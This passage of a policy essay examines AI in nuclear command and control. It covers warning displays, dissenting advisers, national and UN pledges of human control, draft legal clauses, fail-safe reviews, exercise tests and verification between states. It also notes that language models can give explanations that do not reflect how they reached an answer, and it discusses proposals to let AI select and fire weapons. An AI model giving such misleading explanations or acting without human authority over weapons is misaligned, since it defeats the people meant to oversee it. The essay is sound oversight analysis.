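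The case for having officers answer before they see the machine's advice rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence. All the participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment answered before seeing any advice, so the experiment cannot show whether that order helped. People can also anchor on their own first answer, and an officer who has committed to a view in front of colleagues may defend it against good evidence from the machine. The form should therefore ask for reasons and a degree of certainty, and make revision easy. It should also let officers enter "undecided", because a guess made in a few seconds to satisfy the procedure is not an independent assessment.

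### Showing sources and uncertainty

People cannot judge whether a machine has identified events correctly unless they can see the data it used. The display should show what each sensor reported, which reports passed through the same software, and which expected reports have not arrived. This is more practical than relying on the system to explain its result because, as Lin notes, people generally cannot reconstruct how an advanced machine-learning system reaches one.

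A single confidence score can do more harm than good. A score of 94 per cent may measure how closely the signals resemble the attacks in the training data, but the chance that an attack is under way also depends on how rare attacks are. For language models, the benchmark suggests showing several runs with slightly different wording. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, a president who sees only one run has a 40 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation, with no sign that the model usually recommends something else.

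Amoroso and colleagues warn against overloading people with information, and a president woken at night cannot study a table of radar returns. Trained officers should read the full display and give the president a few lines on what is known, what is missing and when the missing information should arrive. The president and anyone else who must consent to the order should be able to question those officers directly.

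### Giving the dissenter something to work with

An adviser whose duty is to argue that the warning is false can offset some of the pressure to agree with it, because nobody will blame that adviser for doubting the machine. AI can help here at low risk by listing innocent events that would fit the data. The list may include an explanation nobody had considered, and poor suggestions take a few seconds to dismiss.

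Colleagues may learn to discount a dissenter who always objects. They are less likely to do so if the dissenter has to name a specific observation that would settle the doubt, such as a radar report due in three minutes. The dissenter also needs sources that have not passed through the software, because someone who sees only the software's combined output has no independent evidence to check it against. An officer whose next promotion depends on the commander will hesitate to delay the commander's briefing, so the dissenter should report to someone else.

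Amoroso and colleagues want training to make officers sceptical of AI, not just familiar with the controls. This fits experimental evidence that people with a modest background in AI rely on it most heavily. Officers would need to see the system fail often enough to recognise the conditions in which it fails.

### Keeping a procedure that works without AI

Lin's condition that the rest of the system should work without AI protects against breakdowns and cyberattacks. It also gives people a practical way to reject advice they do not trust, because they will hesitate to switch off the software if doing so would leave the president without any information about the situation.

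An entirely AI-free procedure may no longer be possible. Mineiro says that AI already processes images and signals throughout the American warning system. A more realistic aim is for officers to be able to brief the president from separate sensor reports, using ordinary voice links and printed options, without software that combines the evidence or recommends a response. This means paying for staff and equipment that may seem redundant for years, and the staff will lose their skills unless they practise. The manual procedure will also be slower, and war plans must allow for the extra time, or commanders will keep using a system they distrust.

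### One warning on two screens

In a hypothetical naval crisis, a satellite detects three heat sources in an area where an adversary's submarines patrol. Missiles from there would take about 15 minutes to arrive. A radar should be able to confirm or contradict the report four minutes after the president's briefing. The incident has two versions, and the same software analyses the data in both.

| | First screen | Second screen |
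|---|---|---|
| Headline | Attack under way, 94% confidence | Possible launch, reported by one sensor |
| Evidence | A map with three red tracks | Satellite: three heat sources. Radar: no report yet, expected in four minutes |
| Officers' view | None recorded before they saw the score | Undecided, entered before they saw the software's result |
| Reasons for doubt | None | Engineers updated the satellite software nine days ago |
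| Dissenter | None | Asks to wait for the radar |
| Options | Two strikes, the first marked "recommended" | Wait, contact the adversary, move the president to safety, or strike, in no order of preference |
| Clock | Time left to save the silo missiles | The same, and the time until the radar report |

With the first screen, the president asks whether the warning is real, and an adviser reads out the score, 94 per cent. Nobody in the conference has any other evidence. The president can refuse to order a strike, but only by rejecting that score on instinct as time runs out. If the president accepts the recommendation, officials could truthfully report that a human made the decision.

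After seeing the second screen, the president would naturally ask what the radar will show. The president can use the four minutes to move to safety and try to reach the other government. If the radar then detects no missiles where it should have, the case for a strike becomes very weak.

If the radar confirms the missiles, the wait has used more than half of the six and a half minutes that Blair's estimates leave for everything else. The president may then be unable to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed. A state with submarines that can retaliate later can accept that loss, but one that depends on its silos will have a strong reason to go back to the first screen.

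## Writing the requirement into law and international agreements

Officials could truthfully say the government had kept its promises about human control, whichever of those two screens the president saw. Most of those promises require only that a person make the decision. Few cover what that person can find out beforehand, and none sets a minimum time for thinking about it.

### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

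The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, quotes statements by all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine. The table includes the main statements and a later Indian one reported by News India Times (2026).

| Text and date | Legal force | Steps covered | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
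| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | National policy | "Human political control" of the weapons at all times | What counts as control |
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Political promise | Informing and executing decisions on use | Which actions are "critical"; ending use |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Policy that a president can change | Informing and executing decisions to start and end use | What the human must be able to do |
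| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Joint political statement | The decision to use | Warning, advice, execution, ending use |
| Section 1638, US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Statute, but only a statement of policy | Executing the president's decision | Warning and advice |
| Pakistan's comment to the UN, 2025 | Statement of support | Decisions on use | Whether Pakistan is promising anything about its own weapons |
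| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | National policy | Responsibility, and control of weapon systems | Who decides, and on what evidence |
| India, February 2026 | Statement to a UN-backed conference | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Which decisions |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Report of national policy | Informing and executing decisions to start or end use | What the human must be able to do |
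| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | Report of national policy | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Which steps |
| India, October 2026 | Statement to a UN committee | The decision to use | Everything before and after it |

None of these texts binds a state under international law. The American, British and French governments made their joint promise in a 2022 working paper for members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), who meet about every five years to review it. In 2024 the three governments and Pakistan endorsed the outcome document of a summit on military AI in South Korea. That document repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly, so Pakistan has supported a broader principle than the one in its own comment.

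Small changes in wording can weaken a commitment. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary said that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In October an Indian member of parliament told a UN committee that the decision to use them "should be taken by humans". The later version covers one decision instead of several, and "should" is weaker than "will". Indian policy probably hadn't changed in those eight months, but the later wording would make it harder to hold India to its commitment.

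Russia's report is the only text in the table that mentions judgement. It states, in an unofficial translation, that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". No government comes closer to promising deliberation, but the phrase is so broad that Russia could satisfy it by involving people at almost any step.

American policy has been somewhat unclear since Donald Trump returned to office. In the opinion article *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) writes that the Trump administration rolled back Biden's agreement with Xi. But in its report to the NPT conference that month, the administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. That commitment covers more steps than the Biden-Xi agreement did.

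### Why "the decision to use" covers too little

Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Before that decision, someone has to establish what is happening and what the options are, which the American texts call informing. After it, people or machines carry out the order, and someone eventually has to end the firing. The next table applies three of the commitments, on a plain reading, to five possible designs.

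| Design | Biden–Xi statement | Section 1638 | 2022 US review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone confirms an attack and recommends a strike, and the president agrees | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out if confirming an attack is a "critical" action |
| After the president decides, software picks the weapons and fires them without crews | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Software launches when conditions arise that leaders approved years earlier | Arguable | Ruled out | Ruled out |
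| Software decides when to stop firing | Allowed | Arguable | Ruled out |
| The president hears a 30-second briefing and approves the first option | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

It is unclear whether the Biden–Xi wording allows the third design, because leaders could claim that they made the decision when they approved the conditions. A similar doubt applies to a design discussed in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026). Ford, a senior arms control official at the State Department in 2020, argues that once an all-out nuclear war has begun, a government would want to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons before they could be fired. He sees some logic in letting AI choose and release weapons for that purpose, and compares this to sailors switching a ship's close-in gun to automatic when missiles are approaching.

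Ford accepts that this would hardly be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement. A government lawyer might disagree, arguing that the president had already decided to use nuclear weapons when the war began. The statement's wording doesn't make clear whether "the decision" means one choice at the start or a new one for each strike. The lawyer's argument is much harder to make against a commitment that covers ending nuclear use, because people who have handed the firing to a machine may be unable to stop it when the other side offers terms.

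The broader American wording leaves the human role in threat assessment undefined. Software already turns raw sensor readings into a threat assessment, and if that step is "critical to informing" the president, a person has to be in the loop for it. But the Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. An officer assessing a radar track does neither, so officials have to decide for themselves what the phrase means at that stage, and they can lower the standard as the software improves without changing the wording of the promise.

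None of the three commitments rules out the last design in the table, because none of them mentions time.

### What American law requires

Section 1638, which the Arms Control Association quotes, makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the need for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Because this is a statute, a president cannot cancel it by publishing a new posture review. But a statement of policy does not prohibit anything by itself, and this one applies after the president has decided, so a missile crew that checks its codes and turns its keys fully satisfies it even if software supplied everything the president knew.

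Congress passes a new defence act every year and could strengthen or drop the policy each time. The Arms Control Association's factsheet lists no later provision of this kind. The association last reviewed it about seven months after the act for fiscal 2026 became law, so the absence is some evidence that Congress had not changed the policy. The review came too early to cover the act for fiscal 2027.

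The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced in 2023 by Senator Markey, Representative Lieu and others, would have banned federal spending on using an autonomous system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for a launch. A limit on spending has more practical force than a statement of policy because officials cannot lawfully pay for what it forbids. The bill lapsed in January 2025 at the end of the 118th Congress.

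Getto also mentions a framework for overseeing military AI proposed by Elissa Slotkin, now a senator. In May 2026 he was still asking other members of Congress to support it, and any bill the present Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will also lapse. His own recommendations go further than the framework. He wants the law to keep AI entirely out of nuclear command and control, and to require a readable explanation before anyone acts on an AI system's advice in any military operation.

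A complete ban on AI and a requirement that AI explain its advice would both be difficult to follow. AI already processes images and signals in the American warning system, so a complete ban would remove tools that help officers recognise false alarms. A language model can write a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, so a law that requires explanations without a way to test them could increase a commander's trust in bad advice.

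### Resolution 80/23

In October 2025 Mexico introduced the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), usually known as resolution 80/23. It "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command and control systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other states voluntarily how they implement them. Despite the word "demands", Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

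| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, which handles disarmament, October 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports the committee vote. According to the United Nations summary, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against the resolution in the General Assembly. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, although its preamble quotes with approval what China, the United States, France and Britain had already promised.

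Before the committee voted, Russia's representative called the initiative premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He said that nuclear-armed states should lead any such discussion because the subject was extremely sensitive, and that it should be part of wider talks on strategic stability.

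RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that France, Britain and the United States opposed the text on different grounds, objecting that it did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command and control. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan thought the text overlooked both risks outside command and control and differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose.

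The Western governments were right that the text is one-sided, since it mentions the benefits of AI for verifying disarmament but not for checking a warning. That seems a weak reason to vote against it, though, because the text forbids no use of AI that leaves people in control. Australia had the same complaint and voted for the resolution, while Japan abstained. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, an explanation that fits the votes better. The request to publish policies and explain how they work would have given other governments something to ask about every year.

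Some of the resolution's supporters found it too weak. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript, Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's original ambition in order to win over nuclear-armed states, which still did not support it. Switzerland said that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons.

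Switzerland's point is more useful to a designer, because "oversight" could mean no more than a person on the loop. The preamble does warn that AI could lead to "shortened action and response windows", and no other text discussed here recognises time as part of the problem. But the paragraphs that follow don't call on anyone to protect that time.

The last paragraph put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly session that opened in September 2026, and India made its October statement during that session. States can propose a stronger text under an agenda item but are not obliged to.

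### Wording that disappeared from the NPT draft

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 could have given human control wider backing, because its members adopt final documents by consensus. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, included the subject in his early drafts. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the second revision called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons, and that the third, which Viet circulated on 21 May, replaced this with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. The wording did not return in the fourth, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

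Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that Russia objected to the reference as unnecessary. The Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea had supported some version of it, and Cambodia had stressed that no state could delegate the decision to an automated system. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip.

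That goes further than their evidence, since Russia is the only objector they name. The United States, Britain and France had brought much the same promise to the previous conference, and it isn't publicly known how hard they defended the wording this time. Russia's position is difficult to follow. In October 2025 its representative argued that nobody could yet say what human control meant. Seven months later Russia thought human control didn't need to be mentioned, though it claimed in its national report that human judgement was already decisive.

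Keeping the sentence would have made no legal difference, because the conference ended without an agreed document after a dispute over Iran. But the sentence's removal shows that states could not agree even on a general statement about human control, so a treaty on reserved decision time seems very far off.

States without nuclear weapons have since made the same demand on their own. The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026. Their declaration warned about AI in nuclear command, control, communication and early-warning systems and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The declaration went further than the Biden–Xi statement because it covered the early-warning systems that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons, as well as the decision itself.

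The treaty has 75 parties, and another 72 states attended as signatories or observers. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. The parties have no nuclear weapons, so the declaration doesn't change any state's launch procedure, but it adds to the number of governments that expect an answer from the nuclear-armed states.

### Whether such promises are worth having

Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit". If national leaders would refuse to let a computer decide on nuclear war anyway, they give up nothing by promising not to allow it, and the promise changes nothing. This is largely true of the decision itself in the United States today. But Ford names an exception, the Soviet Perimeter system, and would not rule out another in North Korea, which has made no promise. His own case for automation in an all-out war suggests a third. A promise that changes nothing when a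 government makes it can still constrain that government later, when an adversary's new missile makes automation attractive.

The votes are also hard to explain if promises about human control had no consequences for the governments making them, because those governments could then have supported the resolution and the NPT wording without losing anything. The nuclear-armed states readily affirm that a person will decide, but resist when others ask how they ensure it. The objection that such affirmations are easy to make is therefore a good reason to ask for commitments that would change how a system works, instead of more affirmations.

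Russia's complaint about definitions is partly fair, since "human control" can describe both a president who deliberates for an hour and an officer who fails to press a stop button. But states have often agreed on rules without defining every term. The NPT, for example, does not define a nuclear weapon. A drafter can also list what people must be able to do, such as compare two sensor reports or refuse an order. This would avoid both "human control" and several of the usual alternatives that Russia dislikes, including "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate" judgement.

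The wider debate on military AI could take a very long time to produce definitions. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that a week of UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a pledge to hold more within two years. About 100 countries had supported regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The talks cover drones and other conventional weapons, which armies use constantly and in great variety. Nuclear launch is a much narrower subject, and most of the states concerned already claim to agree on the principle.

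A more serious objection is that publishing the requirement could help an attacker. If a public law guaranteed the president ten minutes after a briefing, an enemy could try to complete its attack within that time. A government can reduce this danger by publishing the duty to give the president time, keeping the number of minutes secret, and letting a few legislators see it. The public and other states would then have to trust those legislators, so a secret number would reassure an adversary less than a published one. Publishing a rule that an adviser must argue against the warning, or that waiting must be among the options, would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker.

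Binding rules could also weaken deterrence if they prevented a state from retaliating. Ford argues that deterrence requires some risk of escalation. A duty to deliberate leaves much of that risk in place if enough weapons and command links survive for a later response. If too few survive, the duty could leave a state unable to retaliate, and its government would have good reason to reject it.

### Strengthening one clause

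A clause that only requires a human presence might look like this:

> A human shall remain in the loop in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The first improvement is to specify who decides, when, and how often.

> The armed forces shall not launch a nuclear weapon, or release the authority to launch one, until a person who holds legal authority at that time has learned what has happened and decided to use the weapon. Each further salvo requires a new decision. An order to stop applies to every weapon not yet launched.

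The requirement excludes automatic retaliation and plans that depend on a former leader's approval. The United States would need little new equipment, because a launch already needs an order from the president. But planners would have to divide large strikes into separate salvos, and if the president died after the first, officers would have to find a successor before firing the second. Ford's automated campaign would also be illegal. Britain would need either a law giving submarine commanders their own authority or an exception for the prime minister's letters. North Korea would have to abandon its law on automatic strikes, so it would almost certainly refuse to sign.

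The second improvement covers the information that reaches that person.

> Before deciding, that person shall be able to learn what each independent sensor has reported and question the officers who assessed the reports. Software shall not be the only source of the assessment, and shall not recommend nuclear use. Waiting or refusing shall take no more steps than ordering a strike.

Under the clause, the state has to pay for separate warning channels and for trained staff who can brief a president without the combined AI assessment. It also gives up some possible help, because the software could not suggest a nuclear strike that nobody had asked about, even if that strike would kill fewer people than the prepared ones. Ford suggests that AI could let a president who wanted to spare certain targets see the likely effects of a new option within minutes, which today's system can hardly do. The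 clause still allows this, because the president would propose the option and the software would only calculate the results.

The third improvement turns a limit on machines into a duty for the government.

> The government shall design, equip and exercise its forces so that this person has at least N minutes between the end of the briefing and the earliest possible order, including when an attack appears to be under way. It shall not reduce N because software has become faster.

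This requirement is far more demanding than the other two. On Blair's estimates, there are at most 21.5 minutes to detect the launch, reach the president and deliberate when a missile comes from another continent, and 6.5 when it comes from a nearby submarine. Requiring ten minutes of deliberation would leave at most 11.5 minutes for detection and reaching the president in an intercontinental attack. In a submarine attack, the president would be at least 3.5 minutes short and would have to let the missiles land before responding. Even a five-minute minimum would leave only a minute and a half for detection and the call in a submarine attack, which is hardly realistic.

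A government that accepted this clause would therefore have to plan on losing its silo missiles in some attacks, and pay for submarines and command links that could survive. Its lawyers would probably ask to add "where time allows". That exception would remove most of this burden, but it would also lift the duty when warheads seem to be minutes away, which is when the president most needs protection from a false alarm.

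Rival governments could put the first version of the requirement into a joint declaration without revealing anything about their warning systems. The second version fits a national statute that also bans spending on any system that violates it. The United States could adopt both with its current forces. It could not honestly promise the third while its war plans depend on launching silo missiles before they are destroyed.

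## Testing whether deliberation is real

A government could adopt every version of that clause and still train its leaders to approve a strike after a 30-second briefing. To check whether a requirement works in practice, a reviewer has to compare the written rules with the equipment, which may allow things the rules forbid, and with what people do in exercises. Each requirement listed earlier has a failure condition, so the reviewer knows what to look for. It is harder to get access to the evidence and to judge how much a few good exercises prove.

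### Reviews that a state carries out on itself

In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways that error, intrusion or misunderstanding could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* describes an American precedent from the early 1990s, when Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, chose Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to chair an independent committee on the command system. The government later adopted safeguards that her committee identified, but held no similar review for three decades.

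Congress ordered a new review in section 1644 of the defence act for fiscal 2022. The act required the defence secretary to charter an independent committee to examine the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems, including the warning network and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The committee was to look for better safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing on it. The page links to the committee's final report but does not say what the committee found, or whether anyone measured how long a president has to question a warning.

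The mandate may also be too narrow to cover deliberation. A president who uses a valid code to order a strike after two minutes' thought, in response to a real attack, has not acted by accident or without authority. A fail-safe committee could reasonably decide that such haste was outside its mandate, so a review would need explicit instructions to examine deliberation.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams calls on every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement stays central and that engineers can test new technology adequately. Williams thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. AI also influences nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis, cyber operations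 and targeting, so a review of the command network alone would miss much of its influence. She adds that people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. A review would therefore need people from both groups.

It would also need to meet much more often than every 30 years. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of STRATCOM telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. That mission covers far more than launch decisions, but a review that ended in 2024 could not have tested any tools the command has adopted since. A full review every few years would be sensible, with a smaller one whenever engineers retrain software that helps assess warnings.

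A state can hold a fail-safe review without negotiating with anyone, which is a great practical advantage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have run workshops on the idea with experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but taking part in a workshop doesn't commit a state to holding a review.

### Tests, firebreaks and audits

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard set of tests for AI in the American nuclear system. Testers would measure how often a model confidently presents false information, using data similar to what it would process in service. They would watch operators use the software while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether the operators defer to it too readily. They would also simulate attacks on the software and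 observe how it and its operators respond.

Testing tired operators is the most useful part of the framework for judging deliberation, because it examines people and software together. The weakness is that STRATCOM, which wants AI to speed up decisions, would help write the framework and then apply it, alongside the Pentagon's chief AI office. STRATCOM knows the operations best, but an outside committee like the one that reviewed the system in 2024 should at least choose some of the tests and see the raw results.

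The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, proposes a "firebreak" between early-warning systems and the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person would have to carry the results from one to the other. Kimball, the association's director, would keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also bar AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, or new targets once a nuclear war has begun.

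An inspector can check for a firebreak more easily than for good judgement, because the inspector only has to see whether a cable connects two computers. The firebreak stops a software fault from launching missiles by itself. But someone who merely copies "attack under way" from one screen to another preserves the firebreak without thinking about the warning. The firebreak can improve the decision only if that person is allowed to refuse to pass the message on.

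Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to regularly tell a standing group of government experts how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done about the risks. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he also proposes independent audits to confirm that they follow best practice. He does not say who would conduct the audits, and he acknowledges that states have no agreed definitions or rules on human control. Auditors would need a standard before they could begin. The association is working on more specific options with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, whose *Firebreaks* describes the project.

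### An exercise programme

A reviewer needs exercises to test whether a leader would question a warning, because documents and wiring diagrams cannot show this. The exercises should involve the people who would take part in a real decision, including the president, the advisers, the duty officers, and anyone whose consent the rules require. They should vary both the evidence and the machine's advice.

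| Invented event | Sensor reports | Software's advice | What the exercise tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Satellite reports missiles, radar finds none | Attack, 94% confidence | Whether people reject wrong advice |
| The same false alarm | The same | None | How well people judge without it |
| Real attack | Both report missiles | Attack, 96% confidence | Whether people accept good advice |
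| Real attack | Both report missiles | Sensor fault | Whether people notice an attack the software missed |
| Foreign test launch | Both report missiles | Attack, 91% confidence | Whether anyone looks for political context |

The two versions of the false alarm can be compared directly. Suppose teams mistake it for an attack in two exercises out of ten without the software, and different teams do so in eight out of ten with it. The advice would then have made people much worse at recognizing a false alarm, which is the task they are there to do.

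The test set has to include real attacks because a team that dismissed every warning would otherwise get a perfect score. Rejecting 70 per cent of wrong advice is not impressive if the team also rejects 70 per cent of right advice. The switching rates in the automation-bias experiment have a similar limitation. Reviewers should also record what people believed separately from what they ordered, because waiting can be the right decision even during a real attack.

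Participants shouldn't know which kind of event to expect. They will learn to look for a trick if every exercise contains one, or to approve if every exercise simulates a real attack. The organisers must also keep the invented data well away from live systems, to avoid another false alarm like NORAD's in 1979.

During each exercise, an observer would record the minutes between the end of the briefing and the decision. The shortest time matters more than the average, because the average can be high even when one case had hardly any discussion. If nine discussions last 12 minutes and one lasts a single minute, the average is still 10.9 minutes.

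The observer would also count the questions, but teams that know this will soon learn to ask a few just to have them counted. A better method is to withhold a relevant fact that the team can learn only by asking. The fact could be that engineers updated the satellite software last week, or that the adversary's leader is abroad, as Khrushchev was during the Greenland alarm. If team after team decides without finding the fact, their questions are contributing little to their decisions.

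The observer notes whether anyone discussed the alternatives (waiting, contacting the other government or moving the president to safety) and whether anyone gave a reason for rejecting them. An option shown on the screen has no effect on the decision if nobody discusses it.

### Signs of a formality

Some signs of failure would appear in the records before a reviewer held a single new exercise.

- Every exercise ends with approval, whatever the evidence.
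- Nobody has briefed a leader without the combined AI assessment in the past year.
- Discussions became shorter after the software became faster.
- The adviser who argues against the warning makes the same objection each time, and nobody looks into it.
- Officers who delayed an exercise launch received worse appraisals than those who did not.
- The president always sends a stand-in.
- The unit that operates the system also writes the scripts and marks the results.

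Each could have an innocent explanation. Unbroken approval may be correct if every script described an unmistakable attack, but then the record doesn't show how people would handle a false alarm. A president may be too busy to attend, but if the president would have to decide alone in a real emergency, a stand-in's good performance gives little reassurance about how the president would do.

Organisers can easily test the fallback procedure by switching off the combined assessment halfway through an exercise and timing how long officers take to brief the president from separate sensor reports. If the officers need 12 minutes and the war plan allows only six, the state has no usable fallback.

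### What a clean record proves

Suppose people wrongly approve a strike in response to a false warning with probability q in each exercise, and that the exercises are independent. The chance of getting through n of them without an error is (1 − q)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, a reviewer can rule out only those values of q that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that remains possible is

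q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which for large n is close to the 3/n used earlier for warning systems.

| False-warning exercises without a wrong approval | Highest true rate still possible | Time needed at one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 30 | About 10% | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 3% | Over 8 years |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years |

People who completed thirty exercises without a wrong approval might still approve a mistaken strike one time in ten. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 per cent takes about 300 exercises without an error, or about 475 with one. Monthly exercises throughout a president's four-year term, all without error, would show only that the rate is no higher than about 6 per cent. The count would start again from zero with the next president and, strictly, whenever a team's software changed.

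Duty officers could complete more exercises. Ten crews doing 30 exercises each would reach 300 within a year or so, but the 1 per cent limit would apply only to the crews on average, because each crew would have done only 30.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, along with performance-based safety tests. A ceiling could help engineers compare designs, but exercises could never confirm that a system meets one low enough to be reassuring.

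Exercises are much better at exposing a bad system than at certifying a good one. If people approve half of all mistaken strikes, five exercises have a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one mistaken approval. A reviewer who suspects that human approval is a rubber stamp can therefore find out within a few months, so exercises are worth starting even though running 300 is not feasible.

The calculation also assumes that people behave in a crisis as they do in an exercise, but nobody there fears for their family, and everyone knows that no missiles will be launched. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient" because no simulation can reproduce the whole command enterprise during a real crisis. Fear might make people more cautious or quicker to follow the script, so a reviewer cannot correct for it by adjusting the results in one direction.

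Organisers can add some of the strain of a real attack to an exercise by calling people at night, cutting a telephone line or leaving an adviser out of reach. They should not let commanders believe the attack is real, because those commanders might move real forces and alarm the other side. Genuine false alarms are the only cases in which people have acted with real stakes. The state should keep full recordings of these alarms, including minor ones that duty officers dismiss within minutes, and let reviewers study them.

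### Whether one state can check another

The tests described so far require access that a rival state does not have. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists notes that countries may have no means of verifying human control over each other's nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that fear of falling behind can push a state towards deeper AI integration. A government has more reason for that fear when it cannot tell what its rival has automated.

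Nuclear arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. By their account, the two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. They argue that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

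Even a perfect software inspection would show only what was on the machine that day. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the program and check on a later visit that the file had not changed, but the owner could run a different program between visits or keep another computer elsewhere. Inspectors who visited the Soviet Perimeter system in peacetime might have found it idle. Human control also depends on orders and habits, so an inspector who sees an officer at a console can't tell whether that officer would dare to refuse.

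| Method | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The government's stated policy | Whether the system follows it |
| Exchange on procedure | Whether officers can explain who checks a warning and how, and whether their account stays consistent | Whether they would do this in a crisis |
| Observing an exercise with invented data | That trained people can question and reject a warning | Whether the real system gives them the chance |
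| Technical inspection | Whether a particular connection or program is present that day | Other connections, later updates and secret orders |

Declarations are the weakest of these. A state may have reasons to exaggerate or hide how much it has automated, and a government can quietly drop a promise. Kimball points out that the original 2023 draft of an American declaration on military AI promised human control over nuclear weapons, while the published versions do not.

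Exchanges on procedure look more promising for now. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. For example, officers from two states could explain how they would handle a warning when the satellite and the radar disagree. A delegation could lie, but it would have to answer detailed questions consistently over several years, and its own government would have to work out those answers. According to Kimball, the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in its November magazine, argues for cooperative security agreements that turn the political principle of human control into operational safeguards.

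Technical inspection is most useful where human control depends on something physical. Two states could, for example, let inspectors confirm that no cable runs from a warning computer to a launch circuit at an agreed site. The inspection could not rule out a hidden link or one that engineers might add later, but neither side would have to reveal its code.

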